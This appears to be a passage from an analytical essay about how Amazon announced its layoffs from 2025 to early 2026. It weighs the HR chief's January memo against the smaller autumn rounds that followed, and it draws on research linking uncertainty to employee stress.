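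If Frey was right, naming the team did no extra harm to the engineers, since none of them still had a job to worry about. The speculation was about the product, and it started even though Amazon had named only the larger units. An employer might still cite such speculation as a reason not to name small teams. Without an official statement about Goodreads, readers had only one manager's post to rely on.

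Coverage of the later rounds includes little about how the remaining staff felt, so it cannot show whether naming the affected units calmed them. Even with a good survey, it would be hard to separate the effect of naming units from the effect of the round's size, because a round of a few hundred jobs should frighten people less than a round of 16,000, however the company announces it.

### "That's not our plan"

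Team names and personal notices cover only the current round of layoffs, and employees who survive it will want to know about the next one. Their uncertainty corresponds to volatility uncertainty in the shock experiment. In the January memo that Amazon published, Galetti said that broad reductions every few months were not the plan, but that every team would "make adjustments as appropriate".

If "broad" refers to size, the later cuts did not break this assurance. The two October rounds and the December one totalled at most about 2,250 jobs, less than a seventh of January's total and about 0.7% of the remaining corporate workforce. The number of jobs cut in July is unknown, but Amazon described those cuts as limited to parts of one organisation.

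The answer is less favorable to Amazon if the layoffs are judged by how much of the company they reached. Each round was confined to one or a few units, but between July and December the rounds affected AI models, retail, devices, books and human resources. A Kindle engineer could have seen cuts in devices in October and in Kindle five weeks later, and she might reasonably have stopped caring whether any single round was broad.

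The timing fits the spirit of Galetti's statement even less well. Employees feared cuts every few months, and in the autumn Amazon made three rounds in eight weeks. Her statement was accurate because she had ruled out only broad reductions, but an anxious reader in January could easily have missed the sentence about adjustments and concluded that the cuts were over for a while.

Old cuts could also look like new ones. On 2 November, Amazon filed a notice of 95 layoffs in Washington state, with departures from 7 December to 25 January. A spokesperson said they were part of cuts the company had already announced, KIRO 7 reported, but to anyone watching the state's database for warning signs, they would have looked like a fourth round.

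Galetti could not have promised that there would be no more layoffs. Almost no large company can, and a promise that Amazon broke in July would have been worse than a qualified one that it kept. But she could have been more precise. "We do not expect another round of more than 1,000 jobs this year" would have matched the rounds reported since, and employees could have checked it. The word "broad" left them to guess how large an adjustment had to be before it counted as a reduction.

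Long-serving employees could also judge by Amazon's record. The company had cut more than 57,000 corporate jobs since 2022, about 16% of that workforce, according to The Next Web. That is roughly 5% a year between the first of those rounds and January 2026. An employee who expected the same rate over the following year would have been too pessimistic about the months after January, but her guess was sensible, and one sentence in a memo gave her little reason to change it.

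Past layoffs may also affect how staff receive the next reassurance. In the merger study that linked information sessions with lower anxiety, employees who thought their organisation had a poor history of handling change were less committed to the merged organisation. De Berker and colleagues found that volunteers who learned as though the odds might shift at any moment also reported more stress in their daily lives, with a correlation of 0.39. The stress may have made them wary, or they may have had good reason to expect sudden changes.
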